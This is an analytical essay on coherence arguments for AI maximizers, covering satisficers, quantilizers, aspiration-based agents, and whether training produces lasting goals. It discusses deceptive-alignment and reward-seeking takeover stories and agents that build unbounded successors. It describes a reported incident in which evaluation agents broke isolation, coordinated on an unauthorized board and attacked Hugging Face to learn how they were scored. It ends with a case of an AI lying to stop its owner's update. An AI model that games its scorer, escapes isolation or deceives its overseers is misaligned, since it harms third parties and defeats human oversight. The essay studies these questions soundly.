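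One reader asked why an agent wouldn't be satisfied to remain a satisficer if doing so was good enough. The reply was that it might not be good enough, and another reader, BruceyB, supplied a case. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he offers her ten. She knows that she'd accept the nine, because nine is enough. Before the toss, her expected number of clips is therefore:

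0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

As a maximizer, Sally would hold out for the ten, and her expected number would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. She has to rewrite herself, rather than stay as she is, to meet her threshold. Armstrong's "want" is justified here, at least in the sense that Sally has a reason to change.

Even so, she doesn't have to become a maximizer, because adding a single rule, to refuse the first prize on this show, also gets her to nine. Another reader noted that she wouldn't need to change at all if she chose whole strategies instead of single moves, much as a resolute chooser would. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That is true for Sally because only the best strategy reaches nine, but with a threshold of 8.5, either strategy would do. A satisficer has to act like a maximizer when only the best strategy meets its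 target, so designers can make this rarer by setting targets well below what the system could achieve.

The other designs give Sally no reason to change. With a utility ceiling of nine, the tenth paperclip adds nothing, and her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. With an outcome threshold of nine, her chance of success is 50% either way.

An agent could also build a separate maximizer without changing itself. One participant in the discussion considered this the real problem, since a simple way to satisfice may be to build a machine that gathers resources, and the machine may keep running after its maker is satisfied. An expected-utility threshold doesn't rule this out. I think that alone is worrying in a powerful system, because the design doesn't determine whether the system takes the dangerous option or the harmless one.

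Simple repairs can go wrong too. One is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold once it gets there. As a commenter pointed out, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its expected utility.

### Why a ceiling doesn't end effort

Agents with bounded utility are already coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a coherent agent has a utility function, but it doesn't determine whether that function has an upper bound. An agent whose utility function has one is still a maximizer in the technical sense, since it maximizes the function's expected value.

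Some stronger sets of axioms even require utility to have an upper limit. Suppose an agent's utility has no such limit, and consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The agent prefers this lottery to an apple, and an apple to nothing. Continuity then requires some mixture of the lottery and nothing to be worse than the apple. But any chance of the lottery, however small, has infinite expected utility, so no such mixture exists.

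The usual version of the theorem avoids this problem by considering only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If continuity must also hold for infinite lotteries, utility must be bounded. The axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 also require this. So coherence gives an agent no reason to remove the upper bound on its utility, and these stricter versions rule out removing it.

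An upper bound on utility still doesn't make the agent stop working. Suppose success is worth 100, the maximum, and failure is worth 0. An agent that is 99% sure of success has an expected utility of 99. If checking its work again can raise the probability to 99.99%, its expected utility rises to 99.99. If checking has no downside, the agent will check, and then look for a way to remove the remaining doubt. Armstrong makes the same point when he describes an agent with bounded utility that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

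A cost for effort changes this. If the extra check costs 1, the agent would end up with 99.99 − 1 = 98.99, less than the 99 it has now, so it stops. More generally, if its probability of success is p, further effort can gain it at most:

100 × (1 − p)

At 99%, this is 1, and at 99.99% it is 0.01. Even a small cost will eventually outweigh the benefit of more certainty.

But this depends on what counts as effort. Suppose the penalty covers only the agent's own work, and the agent can build a successor that does all the checking for a penalty of 0.1. Its expected utility is then 99.99 − 0.1 = 99.89, so it builds the successor. The successor may have no effort penalty, and it may have no ceiling. An agent that wants ten paperclips doesn't care whether its successor stops at ten or makes ten billion. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalize the agent for the effects of whatever it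 sets in motion, and specify which effects matter. One of Armstrong's commenters suspected that making a satisficer safe would be about as hard as writing a safe utility function.

A ceiling on utility discourages dangerous gambles, but an agent with a ceiling can still gain from extra resources that make success more certain. Suppose a factory's AI has a 99% chance of making ten paperclips if it carries on as usual. It could instead try to seize the world's steel, with a 60% chance of making ten billion clips and a 40% chance of making none. Without a ceiling, the AI would make the attempt, which yields six billion clips on average, compared with 9.9 for carrying on. If clips beyond the tenth add no utility, the attempt's expected value falls to 6, and the AI carries on. But if it could seize the steel with little risk, and this raised its chance of making ten clips to 99.99%, it would prefer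 to seize the steel even with the ceiling.

Some bounded utility functions never stop increasing. If n paperclips have a utility of n/(n + 1), ten clips give about 0.909 and a thousand give about 0.999. The utility always stays below 1, but each additional clip increases it. An agent with this function would want more clips even if it were certain to keep those it had.

The ceiling doesn't make an agent exploitable. The agent may let a trader take its surplus clips, but it loses nothing by its own standards.

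### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different restraint in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer still ranks actions by expected utility, but it doesn't simply take the best one. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. This might be how likely a person would be to take that action.
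2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by the actions' probability under γ.
4. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to γ.

Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function counts only profit. With q = 0.1, it keeps the best 10% of what a human trader might do:

| Action | Probability under γ | Expected profit | Probability for the quantilizer |
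| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheme that crashes the market | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Brilliant trade | 0.049 | 60 | 0.49 |
| Good trade | 0.05 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary trade | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad trade | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |

A maximizer would certainly crash the market. The quantilizer does so one time in a hundred, and otherwise makes a good or brilliant trade.

Its main attraction is a limit on harm that the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) be the unmeasured cost of action a, which can't be negative. The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so its expected cost can't be more than 1/q times as high either:

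Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The expected cost is at most ten times that of acting according to γ when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. If a crash costs 50,000 and the other actions cost nothing, the expected cost is 50 for the human trader, 500 for the quantilizer and 50,000 for the maximizer.

Taylor also showed that no other method achieves higher expected utility while guaranteeing this limit for every possible cost. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, and that action were the only harmful one, the method would break the limit. Each action can therefore have a probability of at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility under this constraint by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as they are allowed.

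Quantilizers aren't coherent in the usual sense. If only the good trade and the brilliant trade are available, each makes up about half of the base distribution, so the top 10% is entirely the brilliant trade and the quantilizer always picks it. But with all five actions available, it picks the good trade half the time. An expected utility maximizer would choose at random between two options only if it valued them equally.

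This can cost a quantilizer money. Suppose 95% of people would accept an offer to pay a cent for nothing, and 5% would refuse. With q = 0.1, the top 10% is half refusals and half acceptances, so the quantilizer pays half the time. With q = 0.05 it would always refuse, but the limit on its expected harm would rise from ten times the human level to twenty. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the actions that γ allows, and the limit disappears. Pressure to avoid exploitation therefore favors a smaller q, which weakens the limit that was meant to keep the quantilizer safe.

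The description "wants to become a maximizer" also seems to fit a quantilizer better than a satisficer. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, and rewriting itself as a maximizer may rank near the top. But MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution γ, even though a maximizer would serve its utility function better.

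How much protection this gives depends on how often people would take the dangerous action themselves and how many decisions the quantilizer makes. If people would launch an unrestricted maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most once in 100,000. Over 100,000 independent decisions at that maximum rate, it would have about a 63% chance of doing it at least once. If engineers launched powerful optimizers in 5% of cases, the quantilizer might do so half the time.

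Repeated decisions add another problem, because harm can come from a combination of actions. With q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under γ, and a particular series of six a million times as likely. Taylor gives an extreme example in which a trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell a share. Another computer records the decisions as 0s and 1s and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. The decisions could together form the code of a dangerous AI even if each one looks ordinary.

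The limit is also of little use if ordinary actions already have very large costs and benefits. If an ordinary action has an expected cost of 1,000 and an expected benefit of 1,001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have an expected cost of 10,000, with no guarantee that the benefit would grow too. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

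### Aiming for a range

A satisficer accepts any result at or above a minimum. Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues in the SatisfIA project have worked on agents that can also have an upper limit. Their agents receive an "aspiration", a set of acceptable results, and try to make the expected result fall inside it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost into one score.

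Suppose a robot's task is to bring home three apples on average. It can take a bus that reaches the market three times in four, and the market sells apples in bags of two and bags of six. The robot would average 1.5 apples if it always bought the small bag and 4.5 if it always bought the large one. Three is halfway between these, so when the robot reaches the market, it aims for an average of four apples, halfway between two and six. It tosses a coin to decide which bag to buy, which gives an overall average of 0.75 × 4 = 3.

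At each step, the agent works out which results are still possible and passes an aspiration it can still meet to the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that this method always produces an acceptable expected result if the task is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers environments that have finitely many states and in which the agent never returns to a state it has left.

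They also show that a satisficer can become less like a maximizer over time. If the agent's task is to get an expected total of at least some amount, its initial range extends up to the highest total it could achieve. But the algorithm may shrink this range when passing it to later states, so the top of the range can be below the maximum there. The agent, which began as a satisficer, would then have to avoid maximizing.

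Still, aspirations about averages violate independence. An agent that aims for five apples on average accepts a guaranteed five and rejects both a guaranteed zero and a guaranteed ten. Independence requires it to prefer the guaranteed five to any mixture of zero and ten. But a coin toss between zero and ten also gives five on average, so the agent accepts it.

A trader can exploit an agent that accepts any result within its aspiration range. The agent buying fruit will pay ten euros even if it could have paid six. It loses nothing it cares about, but its owner is four euros worse off. The agent could become coherent by trying to maximize the chance that the actual result falls inside the range. It wouldn't want unlimited fruit, but like the agent with a ceiling, it might go to great lengths to make sure the result was in range.

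An upper limit gives the agent a reason not to build a successor that will certainly gather as many apples as possible, but it doesn't rule out a gamble on building one. Suppose the robot has a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching a machine that collects 3,000 apples, and otherwise collects none. The average is three, so the plan fulfils the aspiration. Heitzig's team has similarly warned that an agent tasked with returning the expected global temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

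Dima and colleagues therefore use further criteria to choose among the plans that meet an aspiration. The agent might favour plans whose results vary little, a criterion that counts heavily against the robot's gamble. It might stay close to what people usually do, or avoid situations where it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunction or on purpose. They advise against fully maximizing any of these criteria, since this could bring back the problems of maximization. The agent would instead choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

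These criteria might discourage the agent from building a maximizer, but the guarantee about expected results doesn't ensure that they will. Dima and colleagues didn't test whether the criteria have this effect in their experiments. They ran part of the algorithm in small, randomly generated environments with two actions per step, and measured how many attempts it needed to find the policies its calculations rely on.

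## Does training AI to complete tasks supply the missing outcomes?

Developers shape an AI system's preferences mostly by training it on tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. The score usually depends on results, such as whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Training could therefore make systems care about outcomes, which the coherence axioms don't require. This is plausible for outcomes within a task, but it is much less clear that a system trained this way would want anything once the task is over.

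### Grading later outcomes

Yudkowsky made this proposal in a comment on Shah's 2018 post after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He starts with the agent that trades fruit in a circle and loses three cents. He argues that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that run in circles. He says evolution has treated animals in much the same way, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky thinks reinforcement learning would eliminate it. He concludes that Shah's objection never engaged with the original argument.

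Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and loses one point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps and scores 90. A robot that circles the yard first takes 18 steps and scores 82. Training will favour the direct route, even though the circling robot maximizes a utility function that rewards circling.

How far training removes a robot's preferences about its route depends on how the robot is scored. If the score doesn't penalize extra steps, circling scores as well as going straight, so training doesn't discourage it. Even with a penalty for extra steps, the robot could keep a preference for turning left whenever two routes are equally short. Developers can also score the route itself, for example by deducting 20 points for crossing a flower bed. They are then grading part of the robot's history, much as MONA rewards each action partly for an overseer's opinion of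 it.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, one writer accepted that training can make an agent care about outcomes, but pointed out that this is a separate premise, and that Shah's point was that the argument needs it. The writer expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no theorem that guarantees this.

This seems right. The circling robot gets a low grade because its developers chose to grade deliveries and penalize steps. Without that choice, nothing in the axioms counts against circling. Coherence gives us a reason to expect less circling only once we know what the developers grade.

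Another participant called "coherence arguments" the best name we have for a broad family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. The reply's author answered that Yudkowsky had combined a claim about effective agents with a forecast that developers will keep training AI on long tasks with checkable results. The author had the impression that people had always used the term only for the first claim. The forecast needs its own evidence under either usage, and it could turn out false if developers changed their methods.

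The same author imagined a class of teenagers trading pretend shares who don't care about finishing with pretend money and all want to make the prices match their favourite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that students who trade like this will soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to whoever happens to follow a consistent procedure. So selection can act on traders who don't want money, as long as they need it to keep trading. Similarly, training can produce systems that score well without wanting a high score.

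In an older exchange under Shah's post, one commenter pointed out that superhuman chess programs haven't tried to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another described how training could accidentally produce a habit with that effect. A chess program that searches very widely early in a game can use up the computer's memory. The operating system may then close other programs to free some, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training on wins could strengthen the habit of searching widely early on, although the program would have no information about other programs. Nobody reported this happening. If it did, the program would be taking resources without seeking them, and it wouldn't look for another way to get them on a computer that handled memory differently.

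### Useful work without wants

Shah took up the practical side of the question in his next post, which asked whether people will build goal-directed agents. He thinks they probably will, but he considered several reasons and found that most of them leave room for other designs:

- People have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this requires only that the person and the AI together pursue a goal. Someone could instruct the AI each morning, and it could plan for that day and no further. He didn't claim that this would be safe.
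- Pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for an AI to find strategies that people haven't thought of. Shah considered this a good argument, but thought the dangers made it worth looking for alternatives.
- Reinforcement learning looked like the most promising route beyond human performance. But developers train systems in episodes, each a single run of a task that ends with a score, so Shah expected any resulting goals to extend only to the end of the episode.
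- Humans are intelligent and pursue goals. Shah thought this was weak evidence, because it is close to a single example and evolution produced it.

If people will build such agents by choice rather than by logical necessity, they can also choose not to. Shah suggested developing other designs and persuading AI researchers to use them. In the discussion under the 2019 follow-up post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, one participant noted that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. Developers might build it anyway because they underestimate the danger or are racing one another.

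Shah later considered goal-directed AI more likely. When he wrote the series, he doubted that applying reinforcement learning to large neural networks would be enough to produce general intelligence. He later became less doubtful, though it still wasn't clear to him that this approach leads to systems with goals.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a stronger claim in 2023, that the ability to complete long tasks goes with wanting things in a behavioural sense. To finish a long project, a system must keep finding ways around obstacles, such as a bankrupt supplier or a part that doesn't fit, and returning to the same target. Soares calls that pattern wanting, whatever is going on inside the system. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges and crawled to the pantry for apples.

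This is a good argument about what long tasks require, but it sets a lower standard for wanting than it may seem to. Google Maps, Shah's example of a system that plans without pursuing anything, calculates a new route whenever the driver misses a turn. It keeps returning to the same target, though it handles only one kind of obstacle and stops when the driver closes the app. Soares could reasonably say that it has a very small amount of the property he describes. A system that completes a year-long engineering project would have much more of it, but we still wouldn't know whether the system wanted anything beyond that project.

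Shah also suggested that even a very capable planner could leave people to carry out its plans. Kosoy doubted that this makes much difference. In Kosoy's view, people who follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the AI, and people who can understand and check the plan might as well let the AI carry it out.

Her point weakens the case for human execution as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the planner has aims of its own. Whether it does depends on how it chooses plans. Suppose its developers train it on how quickly drivers arrive. It might learn to suggest fast routes, or to hide the risk of ice on a fast mountain road so that more drivers take it. If it hides the ice, it is directing drivers toward a result, even though they do the driving.

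### Goals that last for one task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* defends the idea of AI goals but doubts the usual predictions about them. It explains the behavioural sense of a goal with a laboratory rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If we move the rat six steps away, it might take three steps and paw at the air. If we expect it to take six steps and press the lever, we are treating it as an agent with a goal. A cactus grows spines that protect it from animals, but it also grows them in a greenhouse with no animals, so we learn little by crediting it with a goal.

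By this standard, developers are already training AI systems to have goals. A language model that tries another approach when its code fails is more like the rat than the cactus. But the model's goal can come from the user's request and change with the next one. Shah made a similar point about AI assistants. If his assistant switches goals whenever he does, it seems to be pursuing whatever he wants, which feels to him much less goal-directed than having an aim of its own.

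The essay argues that two well-known stories of AI takeover need more than this. In one, which Hubinger developed in most detail, a system behaves well in training as a means to some long-term goal. In the other, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, a system learns to value reward and later seizes control of the process that provides it. Both stories depend on two assumptions about what training produces by default:

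- The Preference Assumption. The system forms preferences about outcomes that lie beyond the current episode, and these preferences stay much the same from one context to another.
- The Planning Assumption. The system plans to bring about the outcomes that those preferences rank highest.

The Preference Assumption combines two properties that can come apart:

| | Present only in some contexts | Present in every context |
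| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends with the episode | Win this chess match | Get a high score on the current task, whatever it is |
| Extends beyond the episode | Get this user to a meeting next Thursday | Fill the world with diamonds |

An assistant that sets reminders for Thursday's meeting in some sense has a goal about an event after the conversation ends. It may have no goal involving meetings in another conversation, where it is given a scientific problem. A goal can therefore concern events after a conversation without carrying over to other conversations. Anyone who cites long-term planning as evidence of a lasting goal needs to rule out this possibility.

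*Two Tales* raises a related objection to a report on AI risk by the researchers Gillen and Barnett, who argue that powerful systems will take actions to achieve specific outcomes. It replies that this shows, at most, that the system pursues some outcome in each episode. Takeover stories require the system to pursue the same outcome in every episode. A taxi driver heads for a destination on every trip, but it needn't be the same one each time.

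### Could a lasting goal lie behind the short ones?

The taxi driver may have a constant aim of a different kind, such as earning a living. *Two Tales* reconstructs a similar argument from Yudkowsky's remarks. If a system gives useful answers across thousands of tasks, something inside it must consistently select useful answers over useless ones. Useful work often requires considering later consequences, so the system seems to need a lasting standard that takes the future into account. A coherent system with such a standard will act roughly as if it has a fixed utility function over outcomes.

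The essay accepts that there must be some lasting standard, but it could be something like "do the requested task helpfully and without causing harm". A system with that standard would consider next Thursday if someone asked about a meeting then, without having any fixed preference about how the world should be on Thursdays. Shah showed that an observer could write down a utility function that fits all the system's choices, but that doesn't mean the system works by optimizing a fixed function of its own.

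Another argument is that training might produce goals without time limits because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. "Get diamonds", for example, seems simpler than "get diamonds until the episode ends, and then stop caring". *Two Tales* objects that many goals already have limits. Baking a loaf of bread or winning a particular chess match has a natural end, so it needs no added clause about when to stop. The simplicity argument works only if we start with an unlimited goal and treat the ordinary one as a restricted version of it.

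The essay also compares what two systems would need to represent. A helpful assistant has to understand the request and know what counts as a good response. A deceptive system must do the same and also keep a separate long-term goal, work out that good behaviour serves it, and watch for a chance to stop behaving well. These additions don't improve its performance in training, and they make it look more complicated than the helpful assistant unless lasting goals turn out to be simple for some other reason.

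Hubinger also argues from the number of possible goals. Many long-term goals would give a system reason to behave well in training, whereas only a narrow set of goals matches what people want. As with the rankings of off, kitchen and study, the count is informative only if we have reason to think the system draws its goal from that collection. *Two Tales* cites a parody by Quintin Pope, in which image generators secretly draw a llama and erase it before drawing what the user asked for. The large number of possible llamas gives us no reason to expect that image generators do this.

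Cotra's story is more directly connected to training, since developers do strengthen whatever behaviour earns reward. Her example is a system called Alex, which learns to work out what its human raters will reward, including dishonest answers when the raters have predictable biases. But reward in training is a number assigned by a particular process during an episode. To seek reward after training, Alex must have extended its idea of reward to something that still exists, such as a number stored in a certain data centre. A system that cared only about reward in the current episode would do just as well in training, and Alex would do worse if it gave up current reward for later reward.

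These comparisons count against the claim that training favours lasting goals, but they are weaker evidence that training removes them. A system that has a long-term goal but behaves perfectly in the meantime gets the same score as a system without one, so training does little to change either. *Two Tales* also argues that training on many kinds of task gives a stray lasting preference many chances to interfere and lower the score. That would remove a robot's preference for circling the yard, but it would do much less to remove a preference that affects behaviour only when the system expects no penalty.

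An AI might also protect a temporary goal from being changed, and so make it permanent. The assistant that wants its user at Thursday's meeting would be more likely to get the user there if nobody could change its mind. That gives it some reason to preserve the goal, but the essay distinguishes this from having most reason to. If the assistant wants the user at the meeting only because the user asked, it should drop the goal when the user cancels. It would resist only if attendance mattered more to it than doing what the user wanted.

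Some readers of the essay thought that short-term goals could be dangerous enough. One argued that an AI able to hack the computers it runs on could make an episode last as long as it likes. Like an agent with a modest goal, an AI that cared only about its current episode could also build a successor that keeps going indefinitely, so its actions could have effects long after the episode ends.

The same reader imagined a typo in one page of instructions turning a single copy of an AI into a paperclip maximizer, which then gives the page to other copies along with an update on its progress. Each copy has the goal only because of the text it was given, but the goal persists as the text is passed on. Another reader recommended that developers avoid passing a system's earlier thoughts into later tasks, because those thoughts could contain goals it had set for itself. Both comments suggest that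 a lasting goal could be stored in documents and messages instead of in the trained network, so developers who tested only the network wouldn't find it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to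 steal the answers.

Yudkowsky cites the attack to support his argument. He thinks it succeeded because training had removed the arbitrary preferences about individual steps that would have made the agents too incoherent to hack anything. The attack is good evidence that the agents had no conflicts severe enough to stop them, but it doesn't show that their preferences were coherent in general. A group of people with many inconsistent preferences can also carry out a complicated plan.

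The agents' effort to learn about the scorer is a much clearer case of outcome-seeking. They went well outside their assigned setting to get this knowledge, which is valuable for what an agent can do with it later. Shah's twitching robot would never do this, and neither would a chess program with a lucky habit of using too much memory. Hundreds of agents took such trouble to learn how they would be graded, which is strong evidence that training on tasks can produce systems that pursue results.

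What they wanted the knowledge for is harder to establish. At least three explanations fit METR's conclusion:

- The agents wanted a high score on this evaluation, and would have had no further use for the scorer once it was over.
- They wanted to do the task properly and treated the scorer as the best guide to what the task required.
- They had a lasting goal, such as getting reward or gaining the developers' trust, and a high score was a means to it.

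We can't tell which is correct from the agents' cooperation, because agents that face the same scorer have a reason to share what they learn about it even if none of them cares about anything after the evaluation. We also can't tell from the roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack. They may have thought the attack was wrong, thought it was useless for the task, or never got as far as considering it. Some of the agents that pursued the aim may have picked it up from what others wrote on the message board, and wouldn't have pursued it alone.

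The damage to Hugging Face was the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what similar agents will do next. If the agents wanted only a high score on this evaluation, they should lose interest in the scorer once the score is final. If they wanted to do the task properly, a clear statement that the scorer is off limits should be enough to keep most of them away. If they had a lasting goal, some might accept a lower score now in return for access they could use later, or pursue that goal during an unrelated task. Developers could test for each pattern by varying when scoring ends, what the instructions permit and which tasks follow.

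## Can preferences about conduct survive reflection in a capable agent?

People care about how they act as well as about the outcomes. A nurse may want her patients to recover and also want not to deceive them. An agent with both kinds of preference is an impure consequentialist, while a pure consequentialist cares only about later outcomes. Developers might be able to give capable AI systems lasting preferences against lying or resisting shutdown if such systems can remain impure consequentialists. But if reflection removes these preferences, the systems will end up caring only about outcomes, whatever they cared about at first.

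Coherence doesn't determine whether an AI keeps its preferences about conduct. Suppose an AI that raises money for a charity also dislikes lying. It turns down $1,000 to avoid one lie, and later tells an equally serious lie for $200. It could have told only the first lie and raised $800 more. The AI could remove this conflict by counting every such lie as equivalent to losing $500 in donations, by never lying, or by no longer caring about lies, but only the last would make it a pure consequentialist.

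### Three arguments for pure consequentialism

Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about the distant future, but in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he answers three arguments that it would have no other preferences.

One argument is that pure consequentialists will outcompete impure ones. Byrnes replies that he mainly expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent any rival from existing, and that it wouldn't have to be a pure consequentialist to do so. He is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of John von Neumann, who wasn't a pure consequentialist, could do it.

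This reply is much weaker if many AIs go on competing for a long time. The outcome then depends on how much of a disadvantage good conduct is. Suppose one trading program earns 10% a year, and another earns 9.5% because it turns down deals that require deceit. After 50 years, the first has about 117 times what it started with, and the second about 93 times. The honest program falls behind slowly, and might not do so at all if customers prefer to deal with it.

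Another argument is that preferences compete inside the agent, and that as an impure consequentialist reflects, its preferences about outcomes will override the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he isn't sure. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as an outside force, because a superintelligent AI will optimize only what it wants to, using methods it wants to use. He also objects to picturing preferences about conduct as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may use all their intelligence and creativity to be one.

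The remaining argument, which Byrnes takes more seriously, is that training selects for high reward, and the systems that score highest will be those that purely pursue reward. He thinks this applies to the kind of AI he expects, which learns somewhat as a brain does, because developers usually base rewards on a system's visible behavior and its results. He believes human brains produce compassion and respect for norms through a different kind of reward, which researchers might learn to imitate, but he says the science is underdeveloped.

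Scoring conduct directly doesn't remove the problem. If developers deduct points for crossing a flower bed and see every crossing, a robot that dislikes crossing flower beds will get the same score as one that dislikes being caught. To tell them apart, the developers would need to test the robots in situations that seem unobserved, or examine the robots' reasoning.

### Passing a rule on to a successor

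One commenter on Byrnes's post defended a version of the argument about reflection. An AI that wants more human lives has a reason to build successors that want the same. An AI that only prefers not to commit murder itself needn't give its successor that preference, since the successor's murders wouldn't be its own. An AI could also lose the preference when it modifies itself, which is much like building a successor.

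The commenter compares a pure preference about conduct to disgust at picking up insects. You may be happy for somebody else to pick them up, and if your disgust got in the way of your other goals, you might choose to get rid of it. Most people's objection to murder seems more stable, and the commenter thinks this is because they also care about suffering and death. The commenter adds that even an agent that sincerely follows a rule will look for clever ways to achieve its other goals without breaking the rule, which an outsider would call loopholes.

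Byrnes answered that some preferences concern more than the distant future and still carry over to successors. An AI might want people to keep control throughout, no matter who is acting. He also thinks people's sense of responsibility extends to what they build. If you build a robot that kills your friend, you have been a bad friend even if you didn't pull the trigger yourself. He acknowledged that this idea of responsibility might have loopholes or fail under enough philosophical scrutiny.

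The commenter agreed that a preference for people to keep control could last, but would still call it consequentialist because the agent chooses its actions mainly by their consequences. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as consequentialist. Still, the commenter is right that preferences only about what the agent itself does have a weakness. How serious it is depends on whether the agent considers it dishonest to build a dishonest successor.

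Byrnes had also written that Yudkowsky seems to expect pure consequentialism by default, and that his argument for utility maximization assumes it, as in the example of the restaurant customer. The commenter called this a straw man. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky says it isn't mathematically improper to value the emotions we feel while deciding. He only warns that they may matter less than the decision when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. This passage supports the commenter, at least about what Yudkowsky thought the mathematics allows. Byrnes wasn't convinced by the commenter, but he added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

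Another participant thought that anyone who proposes an impure consequentialist should write down how it weighs its preferences against each other. If an AI uses one utility function for business and another for dealing with its owner, then while it is using the business function, it has a reason to rewrite itself to use that function all the time. This is a good objection to switching between functions, but an AI with a single function that counts both profits and lies wouldn't have that reason.

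### Writing a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Moral philosophers have studied how to put rules and results into a single ranking, which they call "consequentializing" a moral theory. The basic method, which Dreier described in 1993, is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If breaking a promise is wrong, an outcome that includes a broken promise is worse for that reason. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that this method works for any plausible moral theory.

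Counting broken promises isn't enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't. But a ranking that treats all broken promises alike counts two as worse than one, so by that ranking Abe should break his. Scheffler (1985) calls rules that forbid this "agent-centred restrictions", and finds an air of paradox in forbidding an act even when doing it would reduce the total number of such acts.

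The usual solution is to give each person a different ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his promise ranks highest for him, even though Bert and Carl break theirs. A bystander can rank the outcomes the other way.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that this goes beyond consequentialism, which he takes to require everyone to maximize the same good. He treats each outcome as an entire possible world and proves that a theory counts as consequentialist exactly when it meets three conditions:

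- Agent neutrality. If two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both. Abe's rule fails, because it tells Abe to prevent Abe's broken promises and Bert to prevent Bert's.
- No moral dilemmas. At least one option is always right. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails if someone can't avoid violating one.
- Dominance. If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y can't be right in any other choice that includes x.

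A rule that accepts any option at least 80% as good as the best violates dominance. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the rule rejects the 80 and accepts the 100. If they are worth 60, 80 and 100, it accepts both the 80 and the 100. No single ranking of the outcomes can produce both results.

These philosophers ask which acts are right, but their method also helps show what a coherent AI could prefer. Coherence concerns one agent's preferences, so it doesn't require agent neutrality. An AI can care more about avoiding its own lies than about preventing anyone else's and still have a consistent ranking.

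Absolute rules are harder to fit into expected utility theory. In Dreier's version, no amount of any other good makes up for breaking one. An AI with such a rule would give up any benefit to avoid even a tiny risk of breaking it, which violates the continuity axiom. But Bales knew of no money pump that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity, so the AI may have little reason to drop the rule.

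### One lie now or five later

Giving each agent its own ranking doesn't settle what an agent should do about its own later lies. Suppose a shop's AI won't lie, but on Wednesday its owner will install a faulty update that makes it tell customers five lies on Friday. The AI has warned the owner, who doesn't believe it. The AI can still stop the update by telling the owner one lie on Monday, that the new version is already running.

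The AI's choice depends on exactly what it cares about. The table compares the cost of lying on Monday with the cost of refusing, for four possible preferences:

| Preference | Seen from Sunday | Seen from Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimize my lies (each costs 1) | 1 against 5: plan to lie | 1 against 5: lie |
| Do not lie now (10 for a lie today, 0 for other days) | 0 against 0: indifferent | 10 against 0: refuse |
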